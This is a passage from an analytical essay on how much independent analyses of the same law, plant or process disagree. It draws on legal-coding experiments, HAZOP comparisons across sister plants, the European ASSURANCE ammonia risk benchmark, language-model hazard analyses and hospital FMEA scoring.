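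Most of the programs gave wrong advice, and they tended to make the law stricter than it is. Having a law student on the team did not prevent this, and the participants did not notice the errors. The computer scientists generally thought the task was simple and spent a median of about 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. One computer scientist looked up "dependents" and found the tax law definition, which differs from the one in bankruptcy law. Several teams believed that a person who had committed fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. A participant on one of these teams said this "doesn't seem right" but followed the text's apparent meaning.

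The programmers were students working for an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to companies with long schedules and large budgets. If most teams err in the same direction, by making a rule too strict, their programs can agree with one another and still turn away people the law would help. A developer comparing the programs would discover the error only by testing them against cases that a bankruptcy lawyer had already decided.

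### Whether engineers notice what is ambiguous

An engineer who notices that a law is ambiguous can ask a lawyer before writing any code. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) studied whether people notice the same ambiguities. They gave 17 graduate students in a privacy course 50 minutes to examine a US regulation on electronic health records, which had 104 lines in 23 paragraphs. Using a guide to six types of ambiguity, including vagueness, incompleteness and words with several meanings, the students marked each ambiguity they found. For each paragraph, they also said whether engineers should be able to build software that complies with it.

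The students marked an average of 33 ambiguities each, about one for every three lines. Their agreement depended on the question:

| What the students judged | Agreement coefficient |
|---|---|
| Number of ambiguities of each type | 0.32 |
| Whether a paragraph was unambiguous | 0.04 |
| Whether engineers could build software that complies with it | 0.01 |

The first figure is an intraclass correlation, which suits counts. The other two are Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. Both statistics can be read on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. The students judged 299 paragraphs and called 216 of them (72%) implementable. Two students answering at random in those proportions would agree about 60% of the time. The third coefficient means that the students agreed barely more often than that.

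The students' training affected what they noticed. Those more interested in policy or business marked 4.4 times as many words with several meanings as the technologists, while the technologists marked 1.8 times as many incomplete statements. Most students noticed that a requirement to end a session after a "predetermined time of inactivity" doesn't specify the length of time. One noticed that "time" could also mean a time of day, in which case the software might have to log everyone off at closing time. The students caught subtle ambiguities that Massey and colleagues had missed despite studying the regulation many times.

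The students often judged a paragraph implementable despite noticing an ambiguity in it. Of the paragraphs they judged implementable, 48% contained an ambiguity that the same student had marked as unintended.

Group discussion can introduce errors of its own. Massey and colleagues cite their earlier research on a similar task, in which people working alone tended to accept requirements that still needed work, while groups tended to reject requirements that already met the law. For a safety requirement, the groups' mistake is usually less harmful, because it takes up a lawyer's time rather than risking an accident. But lawyers will soon become less willing to answer a team that queries everything.

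*A Strategy for Addressing Ambiguity in Regulatory Requirements* (Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger study with a more hopeful result. Its 48 participants identified 373 ambiguities. They could consistently point to words and phrases they believed were ambiguous, but they could not agree on why. The study recommends that engineers flag the passages and that people with other expertise resolve them. This works well only if different engineers flag the same passages, and engineers can each find something ambiguous without doing that. The 17 students in the earlier study agreed almost unanimously on two paragraphs but very little on the other 21.

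### Whether a specification only moves the interpretation

Shay and colleagues concluded that the results of automation could vary widely unless legislators or police took precautions such as writing a software specification and testing the programs rigorously. A specification arguably removes no interpretation, because its author, instead of the programmer, makes choices such as allowing 5 miles per hour of tolerance. The researchers largely accept this. In a passage that Ars Technica quotes, they say that bias enters when someone drafts the code, and that the program then applies it without further bias.

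It still matters who makes the choice. When 52 programmers each choose a tolerance, the penalty for the same drive depends on whose program the police install, and the choice may be in a line of code that no lawyer reads. A specification sets the tolerance once, in language that a lawyer can check and a driver can challenge. When the researchers presented the paper at a conference, they warned against outsourcing such decisions and wanted someone with rule-making authority to make them, according to Robohub. They also suggested a standards body for automated enforcement and code that anyone could examine. The moderator, Harry Surden, gave the tax program TurboTax as an example of leaving such decisions to developers, who made many judgments about tax law that the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

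Congress did not define "undue hardship" in the bankruptcy statute, so federal courts, which have the authority to interpret it, worked out tests for it. Most courts require the borrower to prove three things, including a good-faith effort to repay. Courts in two regional circuits use a more lenient test that weighs all of the borrower's circumstances. The judges disagreed despite their expertise, but a borrower now faces one of two published tests and can find out which one applies locally. This is a great improvement on 15 programs that mostly gave wrong advice without the programmers noticing.

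Centralising the choice also means that any mistake affects every case. Escher and colleagues recall Australia's "Robodebt" system, which charged people with false debts because it assessed their welfare eligibility inaccurately. They also describe a Colorado benefits system that asked food-assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a word that appears nowhere in the law. With 52 separate programs, a strange result from one would stand out against the others. A single official specification has no others to compare it with, so it needs more checking before use.

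Some laws are also vague on purpose. Massey and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires "reasonable" encryption, which stays useful when a particular algorithm becomes outdated. Thirteen of their 17 students recognised that the health records regulation deliberately left open what counts as an emergency. A specification has to replace such words with something a program can test, so its writer must foresee circumstances that an official would otherwise judge at the time. The speed limit programmers seem to have been uneasy about losing that judgment. When the researchers asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself.

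Agreement among programmers who share a specification shows how clearly it is written, but gives little evidence of whether another attorney would have written the same specification from the same law. Researchers could test this by asking several attorneys to write specifications separately, having programmers implement each one, and running all the programs on the same recorded commute. Differences in ticket counts between programs built from the same specification would come from the programmers, and any further differences between specifications would come from the attorneys.

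## HAZOP studies of the same process at different plants

Chemical companies often run the same process at several sites, and a separate team at each site looks for what could go wrong. This produces several hazard lists from nearly the same starting point, though nobody designs it as an experiment. The teams usually use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). According to a July 2025 article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the method began with three people at the British company ICI, who met regularly for several months to examine the design of a phenol plant. Its use grew quickly after a 1992 US federal safety standard.

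### A HAZOP on one pipe

*Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, describes the classic form of a HAZOP study. Engineers from several disciplines meet under an independent leader once there are firm drawings of the pipes and equipment. They divide the drawings into nodes, sections small enough to discuss one at a time.

Suppose one node is the pump and pipe that carry solvent from a storage tank to a reactor, where the solvent dilutes a reaction that gives off heat. The team first writes down the design intent: 10 cubic metres of clean solvent an hour, at 20 °C, from the tank to the reactor. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with parameters such as flow and temperature. As Mocellin (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, explains, these combinations help the team find deviations from the design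 intent, and the team then discusses their causes and consequences. It also notes the safeguards already in the design and recommends more if they seem too weak. Part of the worksheet might look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Pump stops | Reactor overheats and bursts | High-temperature alarm | Shut off the other feeds automatically when solvent stops |
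| More flow | Control valve sticks open | Reactor overfills | High-level alarm | None |
| Reverse flow | Pump stops while the reactor is under pressure | Reactor contents enter the storage tank | Check valve | Inspect the valve every year |
| Water as well as solvent | Rain leaks into the tank | Water reacts with the reactor contents | None | Test the solvent before each batch |

Many teams also rate the severity and likelihood of each scenario, and a matrix turns the two ratings into a risk level.

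Another team could fill in the same worksheet quite differently, starting with the design intent. If it leaves out the word "clean", it may never ask about water in the solvent. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, warns that teams often just pick parameters from a checklist and so probably miss scenarios. Teams can also interpret the guide words differently. Rushton and colleagues point out that some are ambiguous for certain equipment, and others are so broad that a team can hardly cover them fully.

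The team also has to decide how far to follow a consequence. One team may stop at "pressure in the reactor exceeds its limit", while another goes on to a burst vessel and a toxic cloud over the car park. AIChE puts stopping at the excess pressure first in its list of ten common misses, and overlooking where a relief valve discharges second. The team must also decide which safeguards to trust. A high-temperature alarm protects the reactor only if an operator notices it and has time to act, so one team may accept the alarm where another wants an automatic shut-off. Ratings also depend on judgement, and the Government of Western Australia warns in its guidance that mental shortcuts can distort a team's estimates of probability.

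The method gives a team more than one chance to spot a problem. The stopped pump appears under both "no flow" and "reverse flow", so someone who misses it the first time may catch it the second. But Rushton and colleagues say the repetition can be tedious, and people may lose interest in suggesting causes. In *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, Wu and Lind (2017) see a deeper problem with methods that draw on experience. Experts decide what counts as a hazard, so there is no systematic basis for making a list complete or consistent, and a hazard nobody has met before is hard to find.

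### How offshore operators changed the method

Companies also alter the HAZOP procedure. After Britain introduced new safety regulations for offshore installations in 1992, Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten operating companies for the country's safety regulator. A large majority had made their own changes to the chemical industry's standard guidelines.

The companies differed on when a plant modification needed a HAZOP. Some required one for any change to the plant's configuration, while others left the decision to the safety department or to whoever was running the project. Rushton and colleagues distrust that last arrangement, because a small, cheap modification can threaten a whole installation. The companies also differed in how they handled start-up, shut-down and maintenance, which are likely to be more dangerous than normal running.

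Rushton and colleagues accept that some of this variation is sensible, since a company may cover a topic in another study. They chose the ten companies to show a range of practice, so the results don't represent the industry. Because the survey compared procedures, it can't show how many hazards a company missed by departing from the standard procedure.

### What the sites found

In *PHAs at Identical Plants*, Schmidt and Herbig (2019) took two processes that each ran at several sites and measured how much the findings of the sites' HAZOPs differed. (A PHA, or process hazard analysis, is the general name for a study such as a HAZOP.) Hazards that only one site recognised were as common as hazards that every site recognised. The abstract doesn't give the counts, so each group could contain 5% of the hazards or 45%.

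The result allows a rough calculation even without the counts. Suppose a process runs at three sites, and as many hazards appear on only one site's list as on all three. The average hazard then appears on two lists, so the average site has recorded two thirds of the hazards the three found together. The average overlap between two sites could be anywhere from 33% to 60%, depending on how many hazards exactly two sites recorded. That range includes the 42% overlap between the Madrid analysts' reports on the recycling plant, although most of those analysts were students new to the subject.

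Schmidt and Herbig, who work for a process safety consultancy, give several reasons for the differences. Teams structured the method differently and judged likelihoods and consequences differently. Even allowing for this, Schmidt and Herbig found that teams made different recommendations. In the solvent example, two teams might agree that a stopped pump could burst the reactor, but one might recommend an automatic shut-off and the other a training course.

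### Whether the plants really differ

A hazard that appears on only one list may exist at only one site. Schmidt and Herbig acknowledge that facilities are rarely identical, and Rushton and colleagues warn that even small or subtle differences can matter. Identical relief valves might discharge over empty ground at one plant and over a walkway at another, in which case the two teams should record different findings.

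In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, a Finnish dissertation from 1985, Suokas had analysts work independently on the same object, so differences between plants could not explain differences in their findings. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarises the HAZOP results. Suokas measured the share of everything found in an experiment that a single person or team had found. For hazards, this share reached 100% in only one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the deviations that could lead to an accident and the permanent weaknesses that could contribute to one. This measure tends to give higher figures than overlap, because if two teams each found 75% of the total, only 50% would have been found by both. Suokas attributed the results partly to the search procedure, which is closer to a set of rules of thumb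 than a fixed algorithm.

Caseley and colleagues also studied a case in which the designs differed. Britain's Ministry of Defence had hired two competing contractors to develop equipment for a land vehicle from the same requirements and under the same safety standard. Both used HAZOP along with checklists and experience from similar projects. One spent 344 hours on three related safety tasks and the other spent 350. Independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through this phase of the project and again at the end.

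| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, with optional extras | 46 | 40 | 22 | 34% |
| Midpoint, without the extras | 45 | 33 | 22 | 39% |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 76% |

The contractors' designs still differed at the end, but the overlap between their hazard lists had roughly doubled, so most of the gap at the midpoint probably came from unfinished analysis. The comparison is imperfect because a different auditor matched the hazards each time, and matching took judgement. For example, one contractor's "human error" corresponded to three separate entries on the other's list. But some of the gaps are hard to attribute to differences in design. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation, although Caseley and colleagues thought both hazards looked obvious.

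Differences between the designs affected the severity ratings more than the list of hazards. The contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards that were on both final lists. For two hazards, their ratings were three steps apart, with one contractor choosing negligible and the other catastrophic. Caseley and colleagues found a reasonable explanation for most of the discrepancies, such as one design using more toxic materials. They argue that a different design is more likely to change a hazard's severity, or how to control it, than whether it belongs on the list.

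### Comparing sister plants

The chemical company FMC found a practical way to separate real differences between plants from omissions. Downes explains in *The Benefits of Comparing Similar Hazards across 'Sister' Plants* that the company first tried it on its hydrogen peroxide plants around the world. It assumed that any scenario with severe consequences should appear at every plant unless the plants differed fundamentally. Staff then checked each scenario to see whether every plant had recognised, assessed and guarded against it consistently. They found "some surprising inconsistencies", which suggests that differences between the plants did not explain all the variation.

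A comparison like this takes far less work than a second HAZOP, because the lists already exist. Engineers can also check whether the objection about different plants holds for each scenario. If a site has not listed reverse flow into the storage tank, its engineers have to identify the feature that prevents it or add the hazard.

*Alignment of High Hazard Risk Assessment Scenarios* (2022) describes how LyondellBasell, another chemical company, treats high variation between sites as a sign that one of them may have missed a scenario or protected against it too weakly. Engineers look for the source of the variation, then issue guidance on consequences, frequencies and protective measures. This should make later studies more alike, but a mistake in the guidance could spread to every site. A company learns more if each site finishes its own HAZOP before seeing the others.

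Pooling the lists also can't recover what HAZOP itself tends to miss. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They judged that HAZOP and three other methods would have identified 55% of the contributing factors beforehand, including 66% of physical causes but only 33% of causes in management and the flow of information. These figures rest on the researchers' judgement, but a company whose sites all concentrate on pipes and valves has good reason to examine management and communication too.

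### HAZOP as a record of judgement

Schmidt and Herbig don't think their results discredit HAZOP. They call it a common misunderstanding that different teams will get the same results for the same process. They think the method is valuable because it imposes discipline on a team and documents the team's subjective judgements.

The argument from discipline is persuasive, because without guide words many teams would probably never discuss reverse flow. The argument from documentation depends on what the team writes down, and the offshore companies differed on this. Some recorded an entry for every guide word, some recorded only the hazards, and a small minority recorded only the items that called for action. If a record lists only actions and doesn't mention reverse flow, the team may have ruled it out, trusted the check valve or never thought of it. Rushton and colleagues concluded that incomplete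 records substantially undermine attempts to check the quality of a HAZOP.

If a HAZOP records one team's judgement, other people also have to use it carefully. A small minority of the offshore companies regarded their HAZOPs as the source of every process accident scenario for a later risk calculation. That calculation would leave out any scenario the team had missed, and nobody could tell from the resulting figure that anything was missing.

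### STPA and language models

Developers of STPA, the control-loop method, have tried to make its results depend less on the analyst. STPA has a set form for describing an unsafe control action, such as a computer commanding a shift into "park" while the vehicle is moving. Users found the next step, working out scenarios that could lead to such an action, ad hoc by comparison. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a formal structure for that step and reports that it improved repeatability and often caught previously unknown flaws. A related MIT presentation, *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, claims "less dependence on who is doing the analysis". But a stricter last step can't correct for differences in the control loops that analysts drew at the beginning.

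An experiment with language models supports this concern. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, had models from five companies apply STPA to an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. Each model proposed the controllers and their actions. The researchers' software then created a slot for every way each action could be unsafe, and the model had to fill each slot or explain why it didn't apply. Even with this structure, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. When the researchers reran four of the models with different random seeds, the counts usually varied by 12% or less. Consistent results from a single model can therefore make an analysis seem more settled than it is.

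These counts don't show how many items the lists had in common, and a longer list may just be more repetitive. Tetteh and colleagues also found that, in comparisons between two models, matching items by shared words gave agreement 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching them by meaning for most kinds of item.

Similar wording can also hide disagreement. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same plant drawing and prompt, and compared their HAZOP worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. The comparison used only one expert worksheet, and Schmidt and Herbig's results suggest that other experts would have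 written a different one.

Newer models have surpassed those used in both experiments, so the reported error rates are probably out of date. The low cost is likely to matter for longer. The cheapest model in the study by Lee and colleagues produced a worksheet for about one cent, so a company that could never afford a second team of engineers could afford many independent drafts.

AI agents can now draft a HAZOP as part of designing a whole plant. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes one for an ammonia process, with 16 nodes, 67 deviations and 72 scenarios. The agents rated 59 of 104 risks high or very high before any safeguards, using a risk matrix they had to assume. The file labels every entry as an agent's proposal, and no HAZOP team has reviewed it yet. Engineers who start from such a draft may correct many of its errors but overlook what it leaves out. A team that wants an independent check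 can write its own list before opening the file.

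## Seven risk analyses of one ammonia store

A HAZOP produces a list of possible accidents, but an authority deciding how close people may live to a chemical plant also needs numbers. In a quantitative risk analysis, a team estimates how often each accident would happen and how far away it would kill or injure people, then combines the two estimates. The result can go almost directly into a specification, such as a minimum distance between the plant and new houses.

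Between 1988 and 1990, 11 teams from several European countries each analysed the same chemical installation in an exercise coordinated by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, the final results differed very widely, but the organisers could not trace the differences to their sources in enough detail. A second exercise, the ASSURANCE project (May 1998 to April 2001), therefore compared the teams' results after every stage.

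### The plant and the teams

The seven teams came from research institutes, consultancies and a regulator in six countries. They analysed a real plant that supplies ammonia, a toxic gas, to a fertiliser factory. The plant has a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes at −33 °C, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a supply pipeline, and stations where ships and trucks unload. To hide the plant's identity, the coordinators invented its surroundings and weather, as Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) explain in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

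Every team received the same documents, joined the same two-day visit and saw the answers to the other teams' questions. Each then used its own methods and data. The project began as a test of what Aven and Heide call R3, reliability when teams choose their own methods, and moved towards R2 as the coordinators fixed more of the inputs.

The teams had less help from the plant's staff than in a normal analysis. The French institute INERIS supplied one of the teams. In *ASSURANCE*, a report for the institute, Hourtolou (2002) says that this kind of hazard search only makes sense in a working group with the plant's own specialists. For ASSURANCE, three INERIS engineers did it by themselves in two days. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from guesses about things the plant's staff could have told the teams.

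### Which accidents to analyse

Most teams used HAZOP or another method that starts from individual failures and works forward to an accident. One team worked backwards from the accident to its causes, and two relied on checklists drawn from experience. Each team then kept the scenarios it thought important enough to calculate.

Lauridsen and colleagues report that all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events, but that their scenarios differed substantially in detail. Hourtolou compares the teams' lists for the refrigerated tank and the ship terminal. Only two of the 17 scenarios, both broken pipes, appear on all seven lists. Only four teams kept the rupture of a ship's tank, which later produced some of the longest lethal distances in the project. Hourtolou attributes these differences mainly to the teams' rules for screening out lesser scenarios, so a team may have considered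 an accident and then dropped it.

Lauridsen and colleagues warn that extending the agreement on major events to accident prevention would be misleading, because the methods differ greatly in how well they find hazards and the measures that would prevent them.

The teams also used terms differently. One team called an accident "probable" if it was expected to happen between once in 100,000 and once in 10 million years, a range that another team considered very improbable. One used "catastrophic" for irreversible injuries outside the site, while another used it only for many deaths. Hourtolou thinks this had little effect on the later calculations but could seriously confuse the public and officials.

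### How often a pipe breaks

The teams next agreed on 11 reference scenarios, and six teams estimated how often each would happen. For a broken pipe, the simplest method is to multiply a failure rate per metre by the pipe's length and by the fraction of the year it is in use.

The teams counted between 10 and 1,000 metres of the 8-inch pipe that brings ammonia to the plant. Two teams used almost the same failure rate, about one break a year for every 10 million metres. One counted 50 metres and expected a break once in 200,000 years, and the other counted 966 metres and expected one about every 10,500 years. A third team counted 1,000 metres but used a failure rate a fifth as high, so it expected a break once in 50,000 years.

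Pipe length explains part of the variation, but not all of it. The team that counted only 10 metres of pipe estimated the highest frequency, about once in 4,800 years, because it included the chance of something striking the pipe from outside, which made up most of its total.

The coordinators had taken the reference scenarios from INERIS, which did not calculate frequencies, and the scenarios did not specify pipe length. The coordinators therefore asked the teams to recalculate using 10 metres for every pipe, the same hours of use for three of the pipes, and the same number of deliveries. The spread ratios below come from two tables by Lauridsen and colleagues, one for the first estimates and one for the recalculated ones.

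| Accident | Spread ratio, first estimates | Spread ratio, common figures |
|---|---|---|
| 8-inch supply pipe breaks | 42 | 26 |
| 4-inch pipe between the two storage areas breaks | 12 | 19 |
| 10-inch pipe to the ship terminal breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 20-inch outlet pipe of the refrigerated tank breaks | 100 | 15 |
| 4-inch outlet pipe of a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
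| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 248 | 248 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

The first estimates differed by up to four orders of magnitude, and the median ratio between estimates fell from about 150 to 44 once the teams used the common figures. Agreement improved most for the 10-inch pipe, which one team had assumed was in use for 20 hours a year and another for 8,000. The plant's staff could have resolved that difference at once.

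Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm, but their own figures include other larger spreads. The ratio of the highest to the lowest estimate is still 615 for the ship's arm, and it rose to about 3,100 for the truck's tank, where one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. Hourtolou's table of the recalculated frequencies differs from theirs in places. Its minimum for the ship's tank is much lower, which would raise that ratio from 248 to about 89,000.

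For the supply pipe, four of the six teams now agreed to within about 10%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their results all imply nearly the same generic failure rate, and teams that take a rate from the same literature will agree whether or not it suits this pipe. Using a common length of 10 metres also made the answers more alike but no more useful to a planner, because the pipe between the last valve and the terminal is 966 metres long and 10 metres is only about 1% of that.

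The truck's unloading arm shows how widely estimates can differ when data are missing. One team divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. It found generic data only for the first and had to guess the other three, which made up most of the total. With ten deliveries a year, its estimate amounts to one accident in about 4,800 deliveries, while the lowest estimate is one in 67 million. Lauridsen and colleagues call the high figure exceptionally pessimistic. Without it, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest. But a driver can pull away too early, and a team that leaves out a cause because nobody has published a rate for it in effect assumes the rate is zero.

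A reader probably could not have learned any of this from a single team's error margins. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams.

### Whether the teams agreed on the order

An operator with a limited budget may only need to know which accident to guard against first. Lauridsen and colleagues report good consensus on this among the six teams that used probabilities. In the first estimates, four of the six ranked the ship's unloading arm highest. They also say that all six ranked the truck's tank lowest, although one team listed a lower figure for the 10-inch pipe.

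After the recalculation, all six teams ranked the ship's arm first, but only four ranked the truck's tank last. They agreed less about the accidents in between. Two teams ranked the truck's unloading arm second, and another ranked it third from last. An operator could safely have started with the ship's arm on any team's advice, but the next priority would have depended on the team.

INERIS ranked the accidents very differently, with those involving the ship's arm and the truck's tank almost swapping places. It counted how many independent failures would have to coincide before an accident could happen, and treated each one as a barrier. The accident involving the ship's arm required more than three failures, which put it among the least likely. The one involving the truck's tank required one or two, which put it among the most likely.

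Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers ignores how strong they are. Suppose one accident has four independent barriers that each fail one time in ten, and another has a single barrier that fails one time in 100,000. All four barriers fail together one time in 10,000, so the first accident is ten times as likely, yet counting barriers makes it look much safer.

Hourtolou describes the INERIS rating method as experimental but defends the idea behind it. Probabilities are least certain for rare, severe accidents and for human error, which often matter most, and barriers are easier to explain to the public. These are good reasons to show people the barriers, but they don't justify ranking accidents by the number of barriers alone. An analyst who also judges how reliable each barrier is faces the same shortage of data as the other six teams.

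### How far the gas would spread

The teams also calculated how far from each accident the ammonia would stay concentrated enough to kill. For the refrigerated tank, they disagreed mainly because they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some teams took it to mean that the entire contents escape at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank breaks but the concrete wall around it holds the liquid, so ammonia escapes only by evaporating through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof fails.

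For the ship's tank, the teams disagreed about the physics. When cold liquid ammonia spills onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the evaporated share ranged from 8% to 60%. Their estimates of the lethal distance in moderate wind ranged from 185 to 3,100 metres.

The coordinators then set six narrower problems with many of the inputs fixed. In one, a pipe at the refrigerated tank breaks and the ammonia forms a pool. The teams calculated very similar leak rates, but their estimates of the pool's evaporation rate ranged from 54 to 264 kg per second. They also disagreed about whether the cloud would be lighter than air, heavier or about the same, and each case requires a different kind of model.

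Another problem fixed the amount of ammonia released and the initial size of the cloud. Even so, the calculated distance at which the concentration fell to 500 parts per million ranged from 1.5 km to more than 10 km. INERIS also ran one problem through two versions of the same commercial program, with the same user and assumptions, and got notably different distances.

In some cases the teams agreed on the physics but simplified it differently. When the 70 km supply pipeline breaks, the flow drops rapidly, but the teams' dispersion programs accepted only a constant rate. Most teams entered an average over several minutes, while INERIS entered the initial maximum. INERIS's choice is more cautious, but someone who sees only the final distance can't tell how much that choice added to it.

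### What a planner would have decided

European countries use these results differently when deciding what people may build near a plant. French planners traditionally looked at how far a severe accident would reach. Dutch planners also consider how often it would happen, and limit both the risk to one person and the number of people who could die in one accident. Lauridsen and colleagues worked out what result each approach would have given a planner who relied on a single team's analysis.

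| Result for the planner | Lowest | Highest | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal zone if a pressurised tank ruptures | 570 m | 3,800 m | 6.7 |
| Average radius where a resident's yearly risk of death is 1 in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |
| Average radius where that risk is 1 in a million | 820 m | 1,676 m | 2 |
| People affected in a single accident at a frequency of once in 100,000 years | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |

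The lethal zone extends to the distance at which 30 minutes' exposure would kill 1% of people. A zone with a radius of 570 metres covers about 1 square kilometre, and one with a radius of 3,800 metres covers about 45. The planner's choice of team could therefore determine whether a town loses most of its building land or almost none.

The teams agreed best on the one-in-a-million contour, which Dutch planners use for new plants. Hourtolou suggests that a risk contour evens out some of the differences because it combines many scenarios, so one extreme distance counts for less. But the one-in-100,000 contour, which applies to existing plants, varied more than the lethal zone did, so planners can't assume that risk contours are more stable than lethal distances.

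The teams' estimates of the number of people affected varied most. Without the most pessimistic team, they ranged from 20 to 200. But this disagreement would not have changed the verdict. The Dutch limit allows an accident that kills 10 people no more than once in 100,000 years, and every team that made the calculation put the plant above that limit, including the team that estimated 20.

This unanimity is partly due to the invented population, which the coordinators deliberately made denser near the plant than European practice would allow. If a sparser population cut every estimate to a tenth, the extremes would be 2 and 200, and the plant would pass or fail depending on which team's figures were used.

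### Definitions and assumptions

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that scenario definitions and input assumptions are probably the most important source of uncertainty. They rated each factor's importance with stars and gave scenario definition five, more than any other factor. They gave four to the failure rates of loading arms and pressurised tanks and to the choice between a light, neutral or heavy gas model, and only two to differences in the initial search for hazards. Hourtolou names expert judgement as the most important factor, which is compatible with their conclusion because experts choose the assumptions.

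The results mostly support this view. The ratio for the 10-inch pipe fell from 20,000 to 6 when the teams shared a few inputs, without any advance in physics. But in the narrower problems, large differences remained after the coordinators had fixed the obvious inputs. Some came from further assumptions inside the models, and others from poorly understood physics.

Lauridsen and colleagues recommend that analysts define catastrophic scenarios very precisely and report their assumptions clearly so that an authority can check them, though they admit that complete reporting is difficult. Reporting the assumptions is arguably more valuable than defining the scenarios precisely. A precise definition makes analysts calculate the same accident, but it may be the wrong one, for example if they all assume that the concrete wall holds. If the report states that assumption, an engineer who knows the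 wall can challenge it.

### Whether later exercises found less spread

Two later European exercises gave little sign of improvement. In the first, *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007) asked people from authorities and research institutes in central and eastern Europe to review an existing analysis of a food-processing plant rather than write their own. The plant used sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas delivered by rail.

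One might expect reviewers who start from the same finished numbers to stay close to them. But for one accident, the rupture of a rail tank while workers replace an empty wagon with a full one, their estimates ranged from once in 100 billion years to once in 20,000 years. The accident requires three errors: a barrier stays open, the old wagon is still in place, and the driver goes too fast. The original analysis multiplied the three probabilities by ten wagon changes a year:

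0.03 × 0.00003 × 0.00001 × 10 = 9 × 10⁻¹¹ a year

The reviewers' highest and lowest values differed by a factor of 30 for the first error, 30,000 for the second and 50 for the third. The calculation multiplies the probabilities, so these disagreements compounded, and the final estimates differed by a factor of 5 million.

The consultant who supplied the plant's original frequencies argued that some of the reviewers' values were quite unrealistic and that existing data probably could not support them. Many reviewers worked for authorities that lacked good failure databases, so specialists might have differed less. The reviewers largely agreed about which accidents mattered, and on average they attributed most of the risk to the same two as the original analysis, a leaking flange and a collision between rail tanks. Fabbri and colleagues still conclude that opinions varied no less than in the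 earlier exercises.

*Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, describes the other exercise, which concerned an imaginary hydrogen refuelling station near homes and a school. Nine organisations took part. At first each used its usual approach, and the results were too different in kind to compare in detail. Two participants used a risk matrix, with red for the worst combinations of severity and likelihood and green for the acceptable ones. One put more than 20 scenarios in the red area and the other put every scenario in the green, partly because they had divided the axes differently.

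Six of the organisations then modelled four leaks, using the location, hole size, pressure and weather specified by the organisers. For a leak in the compressor building, their estimates of the release rate were close, from 0.83 to 1.37 kg per second, but their estimates of the explosion pressure ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar, a factor of 60. Ham and colleagues think the analysts probably made different assumptions about the building. In the lowest estimate, the walls give way early and release the pressure, while in the highest they are strong enough to contain it.

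## Hospital teams that applied FMEA to the same treatment

The analysts who studied the ammonia plant could look up how often pipes break. Hospital staff seldom have such figures for their own mistakes, so they often rank the dangers of a treatment by judgement. A common method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each step can fail and scores each failure. The method came from the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*).

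### How three ratings become one number

A hospital FMEA starts with a risky process and a team from several professions. The team draws a flowchart of the process, lists the possible failures at each step with their causes and effects, scores the failures, and recommends changes.

The team usually gives each failure three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity is how badly the failure could hurt the patient, and probability is how likely it is to happen. Detectability is how hard it would be to notice, so a failure that staff would almost certainly miss scores near 10. The team multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000 and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

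Suppose two teams consider a nurse who runs an antibiotic into a vein too quickly. One team rates this 7 for severity, 4 for probability and 5 for detectability, which gives 7 × 4 × 5 = 140. The other team rates it only one point higher on each scale but gets 8 × 5 × 6 = 240, which is 71% higher. A hospital that acts only on scores above 200 would address this error if it used the second team's ratings, but not if it used the first's.

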